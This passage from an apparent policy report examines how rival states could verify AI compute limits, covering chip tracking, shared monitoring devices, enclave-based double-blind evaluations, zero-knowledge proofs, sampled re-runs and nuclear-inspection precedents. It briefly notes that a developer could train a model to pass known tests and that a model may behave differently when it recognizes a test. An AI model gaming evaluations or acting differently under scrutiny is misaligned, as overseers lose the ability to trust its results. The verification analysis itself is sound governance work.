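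### Rules for exported chips

Hardware rules can also be lopsided if they apply only to the chips that one country sells to others. The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require security mechanisms for advanced chips sent abroad. Lawmakers from both parties introduced it in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement on chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Chips that American companies install in the United States would not need the mechanisms.

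The mechanism can be separate from the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are facility inspections, company statements and location signals, and the signals are the strictest. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, notes that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced. A smuggler who knew the schedule could bring the missing chips back for the day, or borrow others.

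The bill is close to passing but not yet law. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Negotiations were continuing in mid-November, with the final text due in December.

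Its supporters and opponents disagree about whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not comment on his account. The company already has software that can show which country a chip is in, but Tang and Tran report that it appears to work only on Blackwell chips. Washington withholds those chips from China but is willing to sell it the H200, an older Hopper-generation chip that the software apparently does not cover.

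### The H20 dispute

China has already shown how it may respond to tracking. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia had said that Washington would let it resume sales of the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and told Nvidia to explain the risks and provide documents. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

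The accusation may have been partly a bargaining move, or a way to steer Chinese companies toward Chinese chips, but the worry behind it is reasonable. A buyer cannot inspect 80 billion transistors, so it cannot confirm that a location-reporting feature does nothing else. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group, similarly argues that required location features would create new weaknesses in American chips, which attackers could also use against the United States and its allies.

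The American bill also has a different purpose from a reciprocal agreement. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the chairman of the House's Select Committee on China praised it for "denying our adversaries access to computing power". A buyer who hears this has good reason to look for another supplier. Tang and Tran warn that each new layer of monitoring can push China toward its own chips and so shorten the time American suppliers have influence there. They cite reports that Beijing sometimes makes companies buy a minimum of Chinese chips before it approves foreign ones.

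Features in American chips, like American sales records, would then cover less and less of China's computing power. China could require matching features in Chinese chips, but the United States would trust those no more than China trusts the features in Nvidia's chips.

### Devices that both sides can inspect

A reciprocal regime could fit the same simple devices in every state's large data centers, including those in the United States. A power meter or a network tap works with chips from Nvidia or Huawei, whether new or several years old, so a company could not avoid the devices by buying domestic chips.

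Each state still has to trust the devices. They could build them together, in a factory where engineers from both sides watch every step, or one side could build them and let the other take some apart. Suppose the verifier delivers 100 meters for a prover's data centers and has secretly put a transmitter in five of them. The prover picks 50 at random, dismantles them and installs the rest. The chance that all five altered meters are among those installed is

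(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 3 percent

so the prover has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. The verifier can do the same with meters that the prover built. This works only if taking a meter apart would expose the alteration, which is why the device has to be simple. It also does not protect a meter after installation, so both sides would need seals, cameras and later spot checks.

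Cankaya and colleagues go further by removing the need for a processor that both sides trust. In their gateway, each side relies only on its own electronics and passive optical parts between the two sides. The verifier's processor cannot leak the prover's secrets, because the prover sees everything that leaves it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from MIRI, applies the same idea to a whole system. It keeps the powerful computers that rerun jobs separate from the very small devices that handle security, so each side has as little hardware as possible to defend.

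Identical devices would bind the leading state and its rivals equally wherever inspectors install them. They can't reveal anything about a hidden data center where none are installed, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to other methods.

### The prototypes of 2026

Interest in building these devices grew in 2026. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on verification methods in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that is building some of these tools.

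In its pilot, Amodo connects network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200s and reruns a sample of the work to see whether the results match. This is a small version of the process that Cankaya and colleagues describe. Amodo has not published results from the pilot.

The firm has also tested memory wipes, which would stop an operator from keeping a secret, partly trained model on the chips between permitted jobs. In the method described in samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, the verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the rack's entire memory and then asks for them back. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so the prover can return them all only by overwriting everything else. The aim is to finish in minutes, but in the first test, wiping one rack reportedly took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping solid-state drives out of the rack would reportedly cut the time to 43 minutes,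 which would still be disruptive if an operator had to repeat the wipe every few hours.

The startup Lucid Computing is preparing a testbed, described in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, with two servers of eight H100s each inside a government-funded research institute that runs ordinary jobs on its machines. The system is meant to check where the chips are, whether they are doing the declared work, and which model they have loaded. A separate controller starts before each server, checks its firmware and signs its power readings. The chips attest to their software and model, and a special network card restricts and records traffic without keeping its contents. Another computer compares all this with the declared job and issues a signed receipt linked to the previous one.

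The institute's specialists will then attack the system using a plan Lucid has not seen. They will try to fake attestations, falsify power readings and move data out through hidden channels. The two sides agreed to publish the results even if the system fails, which makes the test more credible than a company's own demonstration. Lucid wants to estimate computing work from power use to within 10 percent and to detect any unauthorized move of the chips. The project will run for 18 months and has no results yet.

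Even if the testbed succeeds, much would remain to be done. It has only 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would let anyone run without monitoring. Lucid says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is unsolved, and that the hardest parts are handling so many devices and ensuring that each one is properly installed. An Amodo progress review, which Lucid summarizes, rates the installation of taps and the physical security of the whole system as "not on track". Lucid's first design also relies on attestation by the chips themselves to identify the loaded model, so a Chinese verifier would have to trust American hardware for that claim. The attackers all work for one European institute, and the US and Chinese governments would each want their own specialists to try to break such a system before relying on it.

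## Proving compliance without revealing models or data

A monitoring device can give a verifier fingerprints of everything a data center computed, but these do not show whether the computing was permitted. Checking that requires a person or program to examine the code, data and weights, which are among the prover's most valuable secrets. Dong Ting (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. If that holds for the largest AI systems, secrecy becomes a much weaker objection to verification.

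The verifier's tests need protection as well as the prover's data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that a test of whether a model could help to build biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A developer that knows the questions in advance can also train its model to pass, which defeats the purpose of the test.

The parties could run the tests inside protected hardware, ask the prover for a mathematical proof, or re-run a random sample of the work in a sealed room.

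### Tests inside protected hardware

Confidential computing runs a program inside a protected part of a computer called an enclave. The enclave encrypts its memory with a key that it creates when it starts and destroys when it stops, so the machine's operator cannot read the memory.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had used an enclave to test its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model with secret questions. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which used unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from the benchmark group MLCommons. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for working with private data,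 supplied the software.

The technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), *Double Blind Evals*, sets out the procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Both parties check the attestation against the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and any code for analyzing the answers. Encryption protects both uploads on the way.
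4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out passages, but those passages can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The approved list works because a developer's secret is how it combines simple operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers. The operations are public, so an evaluator can check that each one is harmless without learning their order.

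Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 percent, a figure they take from Nvidia engineers in 2023. The model ran on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need at least 20 such chips just to hold its weights at one byte per weight. Extending the method to chip clusters is future work.

The test also relied heavily on Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud, and used its own service to sign and verify the enclave's attestation. Google's engineers could not rebuild the model entirely from public functions within the project, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint.

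An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer work together against them. That might reassure two companies but not two rival governments, because a government could order a domestic cloud operator and a domestic chip company to cooperate. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* expects that rivals will not trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. Protected hardware is also generally less secure when the adversary owns it and can work on it undisturbed. Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models, but not for state secrets.

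In an earlier pilot in 2024, OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic tried the method with public stand-ins for a private model and private data: GPT-2, which is freely available, and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 96 percent of the time preparing and approving the computation.

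Harack wrote in April 2026 that this approach could be applied at scale immediately. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports, however, that the pilot did not protect either organization's real secrets. The Gemini test did protect real secrets, but legal agreements and code review were again the main bottleneck. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that use sensitive data.

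These tests examined how a finished model answers questions, and none checked compliance with a limit on training. To check a compute limit, the evaluator would have to upload a program that reads training records and adds up the operations. Another difficulty, according to *Agentic Witnessing*, is that an enclave can show that a particular program ran but not what it was for. A forbidden training run could therefore have a valid attestation under a harmless name.

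### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing about hidden data except that a claim about it is true, do not require the verifier to trust the prover's chips. This makes them attractive to a state that would otherwise depend on a rival's hardware. In simplified form, a proof about an AI model works like this:

1. The developer commits to the weights, and both sides agree on an exact claim, such as the model's average error on a public set of texts.
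2. Software turns the calculation into a long list of equations, one for each step.
3. The developer runs the calculation and commits to every intermediate value.
4. Software combines the equations into one polynomial, which matches an expected polynomial only if every equation holds.
5. The verifier picks a random point, and the developer shows that the two polynomials agree there. Random numbers mask the values so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

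One random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. Suppose d is about a trillion, or 2⁴⁰, and the verifier chooses among 2¹²⁸ points. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

2⁴⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸

which is about one in 3 × 10²⁶.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies such proofs to large language models. An accepted proof shows that the committed weights reach a stated score on public text. A trainer who substitutes other weights, changes the network's declared design or claims a false score has only a negligible chance of having the proof accepted. Anyone can check the proof without matching the developer's computing power, so a small country could check a claim by a large one.

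That would help enforce a rule about what models can do, but it would not show whether a developer stayed under a compute threshold. The claim concerns the finished weights, and two developers could reach the same score with very different amounts of compute. A proof for a compute limit would have to cover the training itself, which is a much longer calculation.

Length matters because these proofs are slow to produce. In 2024, the developers of a system called zkLLM reported that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still describes such proofs as impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), Biderman, Narayan and Ré preferred enclaves for private conversations with a model because other privacy techniques either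 gave worse results or ran several orders of magnitude slower.

Dong's claim is therefore right in principle, but nobody has shown that it holds at the scale of a frontier training run.

Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to the values inside the network, and the verifier asks to see those along a particular path through it and checks that each value follows from the ones before. The prover can produce this evidence much faster than under a leading earlier scheme, although the proofs are somewhat larger. However, opening the path exposes some of the network's internal values and possibly some of its parameters. The researchers hope to fix this by applying a zero-knowledge proof to the path alone, which should still be faster than proving the whole calculation.

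According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, researchers have also established limits on short proofs for calculations that consult an outside source, even when nothing has to stay secret. These limits may affect AI models that use outside tools, such as an agent that searches the web during a task.

### Re-running a random sample

The prover can avoid these costs by letting a trusted computer repeat some of the work. *A system overview* makes this its main plan and keeps zero-knowledge proofs in reserve until they become practical. As with the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose, the verifier receives only fingerprints and the prover stores the original data. The re-run then has three steps:

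1. The verifier chooses some segments at random, after the prover has committed to all of them.
2. The prover loads the code, data and starting weights for those segments into computers with no outside connection.
3. The computers check the data against the fingerprints, repeat the calculation and release an answer in a format agreed in advance, such as pass or fail.

Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP consists of 100,000 equal segments, and the operator has falsified 1 percent of them because the chips were doing something else at the time. If re-running a false segment always exposes it, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Checking 300 serial numbers would give the same chance of finding a 1 percent gap in a hall of chips. The verifier would repeat 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.3 percent of the work, which 1,000 advanced chips could do in about nine days. *A system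 overview* sets a target for the whole verification system of less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The recomputation in this example would leave room within that target for the system's other costs.

However, 1 percent of this run is 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the limit for an entire training run in the MIRI draft treaty. To have the same chance of catching a falsified 0.1 percent, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks and would repeat 3 percent of the work. Dividing the run into a million smaller segments would bring this back down to 0.3 percent, but the operator would then have to save the model's full state a million times. At 14 bytes for each of 100 billion weights, that is 1.4 million terabytes, or about 47,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

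Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed computers, but only if they needed much less computing than they do now. If a proof took a thousand times as much computing as the work itself, proving those 300 segments would take three times as much as the original training run.

Fewer checks may be enough to deter cheating. *A system overview* uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied adversaries that want to cheat undetected. Such an adversary will not cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If that loss is slightly more than ten times the gain, a 10 percent chance of detection is enough, and 11 random checks provide it. This reasoning fails if one secret run could decide the competition, because even the largest penalty might then be too small.

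Re-running also has technical problems. A chip can give slightly different results when it repeats a calculation, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and Harack and colleagues warn that a prover might hide data in them. Another unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues, is how to spot code and data designed to pass a partial re-run while concealing something else.

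False alarms could be as damaging as missed violations. *A system overview* describes a system that would screen millions of workloads a day. If honest workloads failed one in 100,000 checks, a million checks a day would produce ten false alarms. Treating each one as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but dismissing them all would give a real cheater an excuse. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, with the prover disclosing more at each stage until they could tell a fault from a violation.

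The three methods compare as follows.

| Method | What the parties must trust | Extra computing | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in enclaves | That the chip manufacturer and cloud operator will not work together against a user | Under 5 percent | One Gemini model on one H100 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the proof software | Many times the original work | 13 billion parameters in 2024, for one pass |
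| Re-running samples | The guards, the sealed room and each side's own checking hardware | 0.3 percent in the example above | One rack, in a pilot without published results |

The method that requires the least trust in hardware or people is the furthest from working at scale. Re-running looks like the best near-term choice for rival states because it replaces trust in a chip company with physical security that both sides can inspect.

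### From commitment to verdict

Harack and colleagues combine several of these tools in a scheme they call verifiable confidential computing. Ideally, nobody else could see what the prover computed, but the prover could later prove exactly and completely what it was. They know of no existing system that achieves this, but they expect states could approximate it. Each step depends on assumptions that a determined cheater would try to break.

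| Step | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Both sides inspect the prover's data center and a neutral one, then monitor them | Inspectors find any hidden equipment, and nobody alters the hardware later |
| Isolation | A controlled boundary around each site prevents data from crossing unnoticed | No other channel exists, including radio signals, sound and people carrying drives |
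| Commitment | The prover's hardware produces commitments to its code, inputs and outputs | Nobody has stolen the hardware's keys, and the commitments cover all the work |
| Disclosure | The prover sends the original data in encrypted form to the neutral site, which compares it with the commitments | The prover has kept the data, and neither government can extract it from the site |
| Testing | The verifier's secret tests run on the prover's secret data | The tests catch violations, and software can apply the rule without human judgment |
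| Verdict | Both sides see the result, and the neutral site deletes the data | The result contains no hidden message, and the deletion is complete |

Either enclaves or special network equipment can produce the commitments. Enclaves already exist in leading chips, while the network equipment needs more development. A regime could use both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two separate systems.

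The scheme's main strength is that the tests examine the actual data. A power meter can show that chips were heavily used, but a program at the neutral site could read the training code and count the operations. The prover also keeps control of its own data center.

Its security is much less certain. Harack and colleagues say that no civilian AI data center is currently thought able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and that reaching that standard would take years. Every step in the table depends on this security. The scheme also excludes computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because a model could send data out or bring it in through them. This exclusion matters more as AI agents do more of their work online.

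The verifier's tests also pose a risk, since a program that claims to look for violations could be written to extract secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations" to check that a secret test does what its owner claims, but they accept that these may never be perfect. Limiting the tests' output helps a great deal, though it protects a model's weights better than the ideas behind them. If a malicious verifier received a million pass-or-fail verdicts a day and could turn each into one bit of stolen data, it would need about 4,400 years to copy a 200-gigabyte model. It would need less than half an hour to copy a page of training settings, at perhaps 20,000 bits. The prover sees the verdicts too, so a burst of unexplained failures would expose the theft, but a slower leak might go unnoticed.

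### What still leaks

Daley cites a study of minimal disclosure, which means verifying a claim while revealing as little else as possible. The study demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks. Negotiators could use such measurements to set a limit on leaks, as they would on inspections. Daley cautions that this does not show a whole regime could contain its leaks against a hostile state.

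Daley also points out that a zero-knowledge protocol limits only what its own messages reveal, so their timing and number can still be informative. If a developer files a proof whenever it finishes a training run, its rival can count the runs and measure the gaps between them. Filing one combined proof every 90 days would hide this, but a developer could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP between filings. It would be better to file a combined proof of the same size every day, whatever the chips had been doing. The developer would then have to produce proofs even on quiet days, which is practical only if proofs take little compute.

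The parties would also have to fix the questions in advance. If a verifier could ask whether a run was above any threshold it chose, it could halve the range of possible sizes with each answer. Ten truthful yes-or-no answers would narrow the range by a factor of 1,024.

Physical signals are harder to control than messages. Harack and colleagues note that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a chip even when it uses confidential computing. Averages over longer periods do not carry the same risk, but they still help an analyst estimate how much computing took place and what kind. The 2024 pilot's report raises a related concern that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal something about the model. A test on a single H100 cannot show how serious that leak would be.

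### Chips outside the system

A proof about declared chips, like a monitoring device installed on them, gives no evidence about undeclared ones. Harack and colleagues' scheme covers all the computing in a designated part of a state's infrastructure, and the state decides what to designate. A state could submit valid proofs for every declared data center and still train a forbidden model somewhere else.

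Even a small share of undeclared chips could matter. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, on the estimates above. If it left 1 percent of them undeclared, those 20,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, six times the European threshold. The United States has about seven times as much compute, so 1 percent of its chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. Beijing could therefore reasonably ask for a more accurate count of American chips than Washington would need of Chinese ones.

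Cryptography makes declared sites harder to misuse, which gives a cheater more reason to build a hidden one. It does not help to find chips at hidden sites, so physical inspection would still be necessary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready for use now. The same paper describes a framework for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice inspections with hardware attestation, continuous monitoring and destroying sample chips to examine them. The framework's designers think that level is not yet feasible.

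### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the American government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies described the findings as no immediate threat to the public and said they had restricted access to them. It is not known whether the weaknesses affect any of the tools described here.

The consequences would depend on which cryptographic tool was weak. If a prover could find two files with the same fingerprint, a single fingerprint would commit it to both, and it could use one for a forbidden run and show the verifier the other. If someone could forge digital signatures, an attestation would no longer prove which software was running. Weak encryption would expose the prover's data instead, since a rival could intercept it on its way to the neutral site and decode it years later.

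States could reduce some of these risks by having provers fingerprint each file with two unrelated hash functions, so that a cheater would need a pair of files that matched under both. A cheater also has to prepare such a pair before making the commitment. Finding a different file to match an old fingerprint is much harder, so a weakness discovered later would not necessarily undo earlier commitments. Encrypted secrets lack this protection, because a copy made today could be decrypted if a weakness is found while the secret still matters.

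Restricted access can also give two states very different grounds for trusting the same tools. The American government has information about these weaknesses that China presumably lacks. If the United States proposed a hash function for a treaty, China could not rule out that American experts already knew how to defeat it. China might likewise keep its own discoveries secret.

This uncertainty weakens an argument in *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, an essay published in June 2026. Governments and companies can often refuse scrutiny because they have legitimate secrets to protect. The essay argues that if a check demonstrably reveals none of those secrets, refusing it amounts to admitting a violation. But a state that suspects a flaw in the cryptography could refuse because it fears exposing its secrets, even if it has committed no violation. Its rival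 could then misread the refusal, just as American officials misread Iraq's obstruction.

Dong proposes that rivals develop the verification tools together. Dong argues that from Beijing's perspective, evaluations built around American companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. Washington, meanwhile, gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that outsiders cannot verify. Dong wants scientists from both countries to work out, before political trust exists, what evidence to require and how to check it without exposing weights or trade secrets. The checks would have to be continuous, because developers update models quickly and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. If a government still refused the checks after this joint work, its rival could ask which step it thought would leak information, and engineers from both sides could test that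 step.

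## Who holds the monitoring data

Even a verification check that leaks almost no information needs records of chips, power and network traffic, and someone has to store them until a verifier asks about them. Whoever stores them may be able to read, alter, lose or share them. Rival states could keep their own records, exchange copies, give them to an international body, or have a neutral data center test them and release only the result.

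| Arrangement | Who can read the data | Who could alter it | Who learns of a violation first | What remains if a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state keeps its own | The prover | The prover, until it hands over fingerprints | The prover's government | Fingerprints that nobody can check |
| Rivals exchange records | Both governments | The sender, before sending | Whichever government analyzes its copy faster | Every copy already sent |
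| An international body holds them | Its staff, and in some designs every member | Its staff, unless devices sign the data or members have copies | Its staff, or all members at once | The archive, without new data |
| A neutral data center tests them | Nobody, if the design works | The prover, until it hands over fingerprints | Both sides together | Past verdicts, and any chips left at the site |

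### Keeping records at home or exchanging them

A state that keeps its own records exposes the least. Cryptographic commitments would stop it from changing those records unnoticed, but not from losing them, and an operator that had run a forbidden job could blame a failed hard drive. The parties would therefore have to count missing data as a failed check, which would sometimes catch honest states. If storage loses one segment in 10,000 and the verifier asks for 300, an honest prover fails with a probability of

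1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3 percent

With two independent copies of everything, the probability drops to about three in a million.

The parties also have to decide how long the prover must keep its data. A two-year archive could let the verifier check a defector's report of a forbidden run that took place two years earlier, but it would also give hackers more to steal. For a chatbot service that sends a billion answers a day, the archive would fill about 4,900 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

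Under this arrangement, the prover's government is the first to learn if one of its companies breaks the rules, and it can choose to say nothing. If the government leaves the agreement, it takes all the data with it.

The United States and Russia exchanged records directly under New START. Each side could compare the figures with its own satellite images, and neither had to trust a third party. The same arrangement for AI would give each government's intelligence agencies a copy of the other's chip logs. The recipient could promise to delete the logs after a year but could not prove that it had kept no other copy. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, the United States still had 12 years of Russian declarations.

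Exchange also becomes unwieldy as more states join. Two states need one channel, but ten need 45, and each of the ten would hold the secrets of nine others. If only the two largest powers exchanged records, every other state would have to trust what those two said about each other.

### How scientists tested shared monitoring

Nuclear test ban history shows why other countries might not want to rely on a great power's account of its own data. In September 1957, the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion to contain all its radioactive products. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, announced that instruments had detected the seismic signals only up to 400 kilometers away. After scientists protested, it corrected the figure to 3,700 kilometers, because a station in Alaska had recorded the explosion (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*).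 The first figure would have made a test ban look much harder to verify.

In 1958, experts in Geneva considered a British design for a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts. The network would have left some tremors unexplained, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites of those tremors. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year and American experts about 100.

Seismologists later tried to settle such questions jointly. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded after a meeting in 1973 that occasional conferences would achieve little. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a standing Group of Scientific Experts, 20 years before there was a treaty for it to serve. The group designed a system in which stations would routinely report a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and send full recordings only when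 someone asked about a particular event. AI data centers could likewise report daily totals automatically and provide detailed logs only on request.

The group ran three worldwide tests. In the second, in 1991, experimental data centers in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analyzed data from the same network. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reported that 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 days. The centers received about 65,000 signal detections. A fifth arrived late, and more than half did not match any known event. All four centers reported only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins.

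The four centers cooperated closely and compared their lists every day, so these differences were not a sign of bad faith. Rivals comparing AI records for the first time during a crisis might mistake similar differences for cheating.

The third test, from 1995 to 2000, replaced the four centers with one prototype in Arlington, Virginia, where visiting scientists from many countries worked alongside Americans. More than 50 countries took part, and the center listed 99,212 events. A 1996 report to the Conference on Disarmament concluded that a single center was workable and effective. The prototype's software then moved in stages to a permanent center in Vienna, ending in early 2002.

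Most of the signals in these tests came from earthquakes. As of the 1991 report, the group had not addressed how to identify a signal's source, which matters most for accusing a state of a secret nuclear test. It had shown that rivals could collect and share data, which is easier than agreeing that one of them has cheated.

### An open archive

The Vienna center belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) and processes data from more than 300 monitoring facilities. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, the data belong to the member states. Every signatory is entitled to all the data, raw and analyzed, and each government judges for itself whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. Because many governments can hold copies, the staff in Vienna could not easily alter a record unnoticed.

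The center operates even though the treaty is not in force and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. A commission of the 187 signatories runs the system provisionally (CTBTO 2025). More than 90 percent of the 337 planned facilities are working, according to CTBTO's *Verification Regime*. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

All members have equal access to the data, but not all can make equal use of it. Before 2022, a country without its own seismologists had the same rights as the United States but was much less likely to detect a small explosion. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes a program the organization started that year to train national specialists and help the least developed countries with equipment.

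Members also disagreed about whether anyone could use the data for other purposes. The network detected the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people, but had no arrangements for sharing its data. *Nuclear Testing*, by the American nonprofit NTI, says the disaster helped persuade members to allow some civil uses. Outside researchers can now obtain data under contract, but only for projects the CTBTO approves and only for certain regions and periods.

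The treaty text, which Nuke Watch reproduces, also bars the other parties from taking away a state's membership, so they could not cut off its access to the data by expelling it. If a state left voluntarily, the others would keep the archive but might lose new data from stations on its territory.

This openness works because seismic data reveals little about the host country. Sending detailed chip logs to 187 governments would expose far more. An AI agreement could instead give every member only the fingerprints of those logs. Two large powers could not then quietly agree to replace an embarrassing record, because every other member would have the original fingerprint.

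### A confidential archive

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) holds secrets that are more like an AI company's. Its inspectors see factory layouts and production figures when they check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency's statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. Its 1972 model inspection agreement requires the agency to request only the minimum information it needs. The agency may share specific information with staff who need it for their duties and with its 35-state Board of Governors, but not with other governments. It may publish summaries only if the states concerned agree.

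Two further rules would suit AI well. If a state considers a facility's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on the state's premises and leave them there. A state can also object to individual inspectors. An additional protocol, adopted in 1997, requires the agency to protect confidential information under a strict system that the board must approve and periodically review.

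The agency's staff normally learn of a possible violation first, and the board then decides how to respond. The countries most advanced in nuclear technology have seats on the board, so leading states have privileged access to the findings. The board's papers also leak, and journalists often obtain confidential reports on Iran's nuclear program the day board members receive them. These reports are summaries, not raw inspection data, but an AI body would have to expect that anything it sent to 35 governments would soon become public.

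### How UNSCOM's data reached American intelligence

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows what can happen when inspectors depend on one government's technology. The Security Council created it in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported, according to *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999).

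UNSCOM listened to the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services to learn what they were hiding, but it relied on national intelligence agencies to interpret it. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that inspectors recorded the traffic with commercial equipment in 1996 and 1997, and that the recordings went by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States. By 1998, a new device was sending intercepts by satellite to the U.S. National Security Agency, which relayed some of them back to UNSCOM, according to press reports in the Irish Times article *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*.

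American officials admitted keeping the material that did not bear on UNSCOM's work. They blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its leader. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* also cites press reports that intelligence gathered through UNSCOM helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

A separate operation had nothing to do with disarmament. In 1996, American technicians installed equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its office in Baghdad. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that they had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and UNSCOM's current and former heads denied knowing about the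 operation and feared that such reports would make future arms control agreements harder to verify. The White House and State Department declined to comment directly.

In both operations, American intelligence could collect the data without breaking into UNSCOM's files, because Americans supplied or ran the equipment. Rules about who could open those files would not have prevented this. An AI verification regime would run the same risk if one American company stored all the logs, or one Chinese factory built and serviced all the power meters.

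The UN panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended in March 1999 that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. Amorim also called for the UN to employ inspectors directly where possible instead of borrowing them from governments, and to use the monitoring system only for its official purpose. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body that followed these principles.

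### Leaks and accusations

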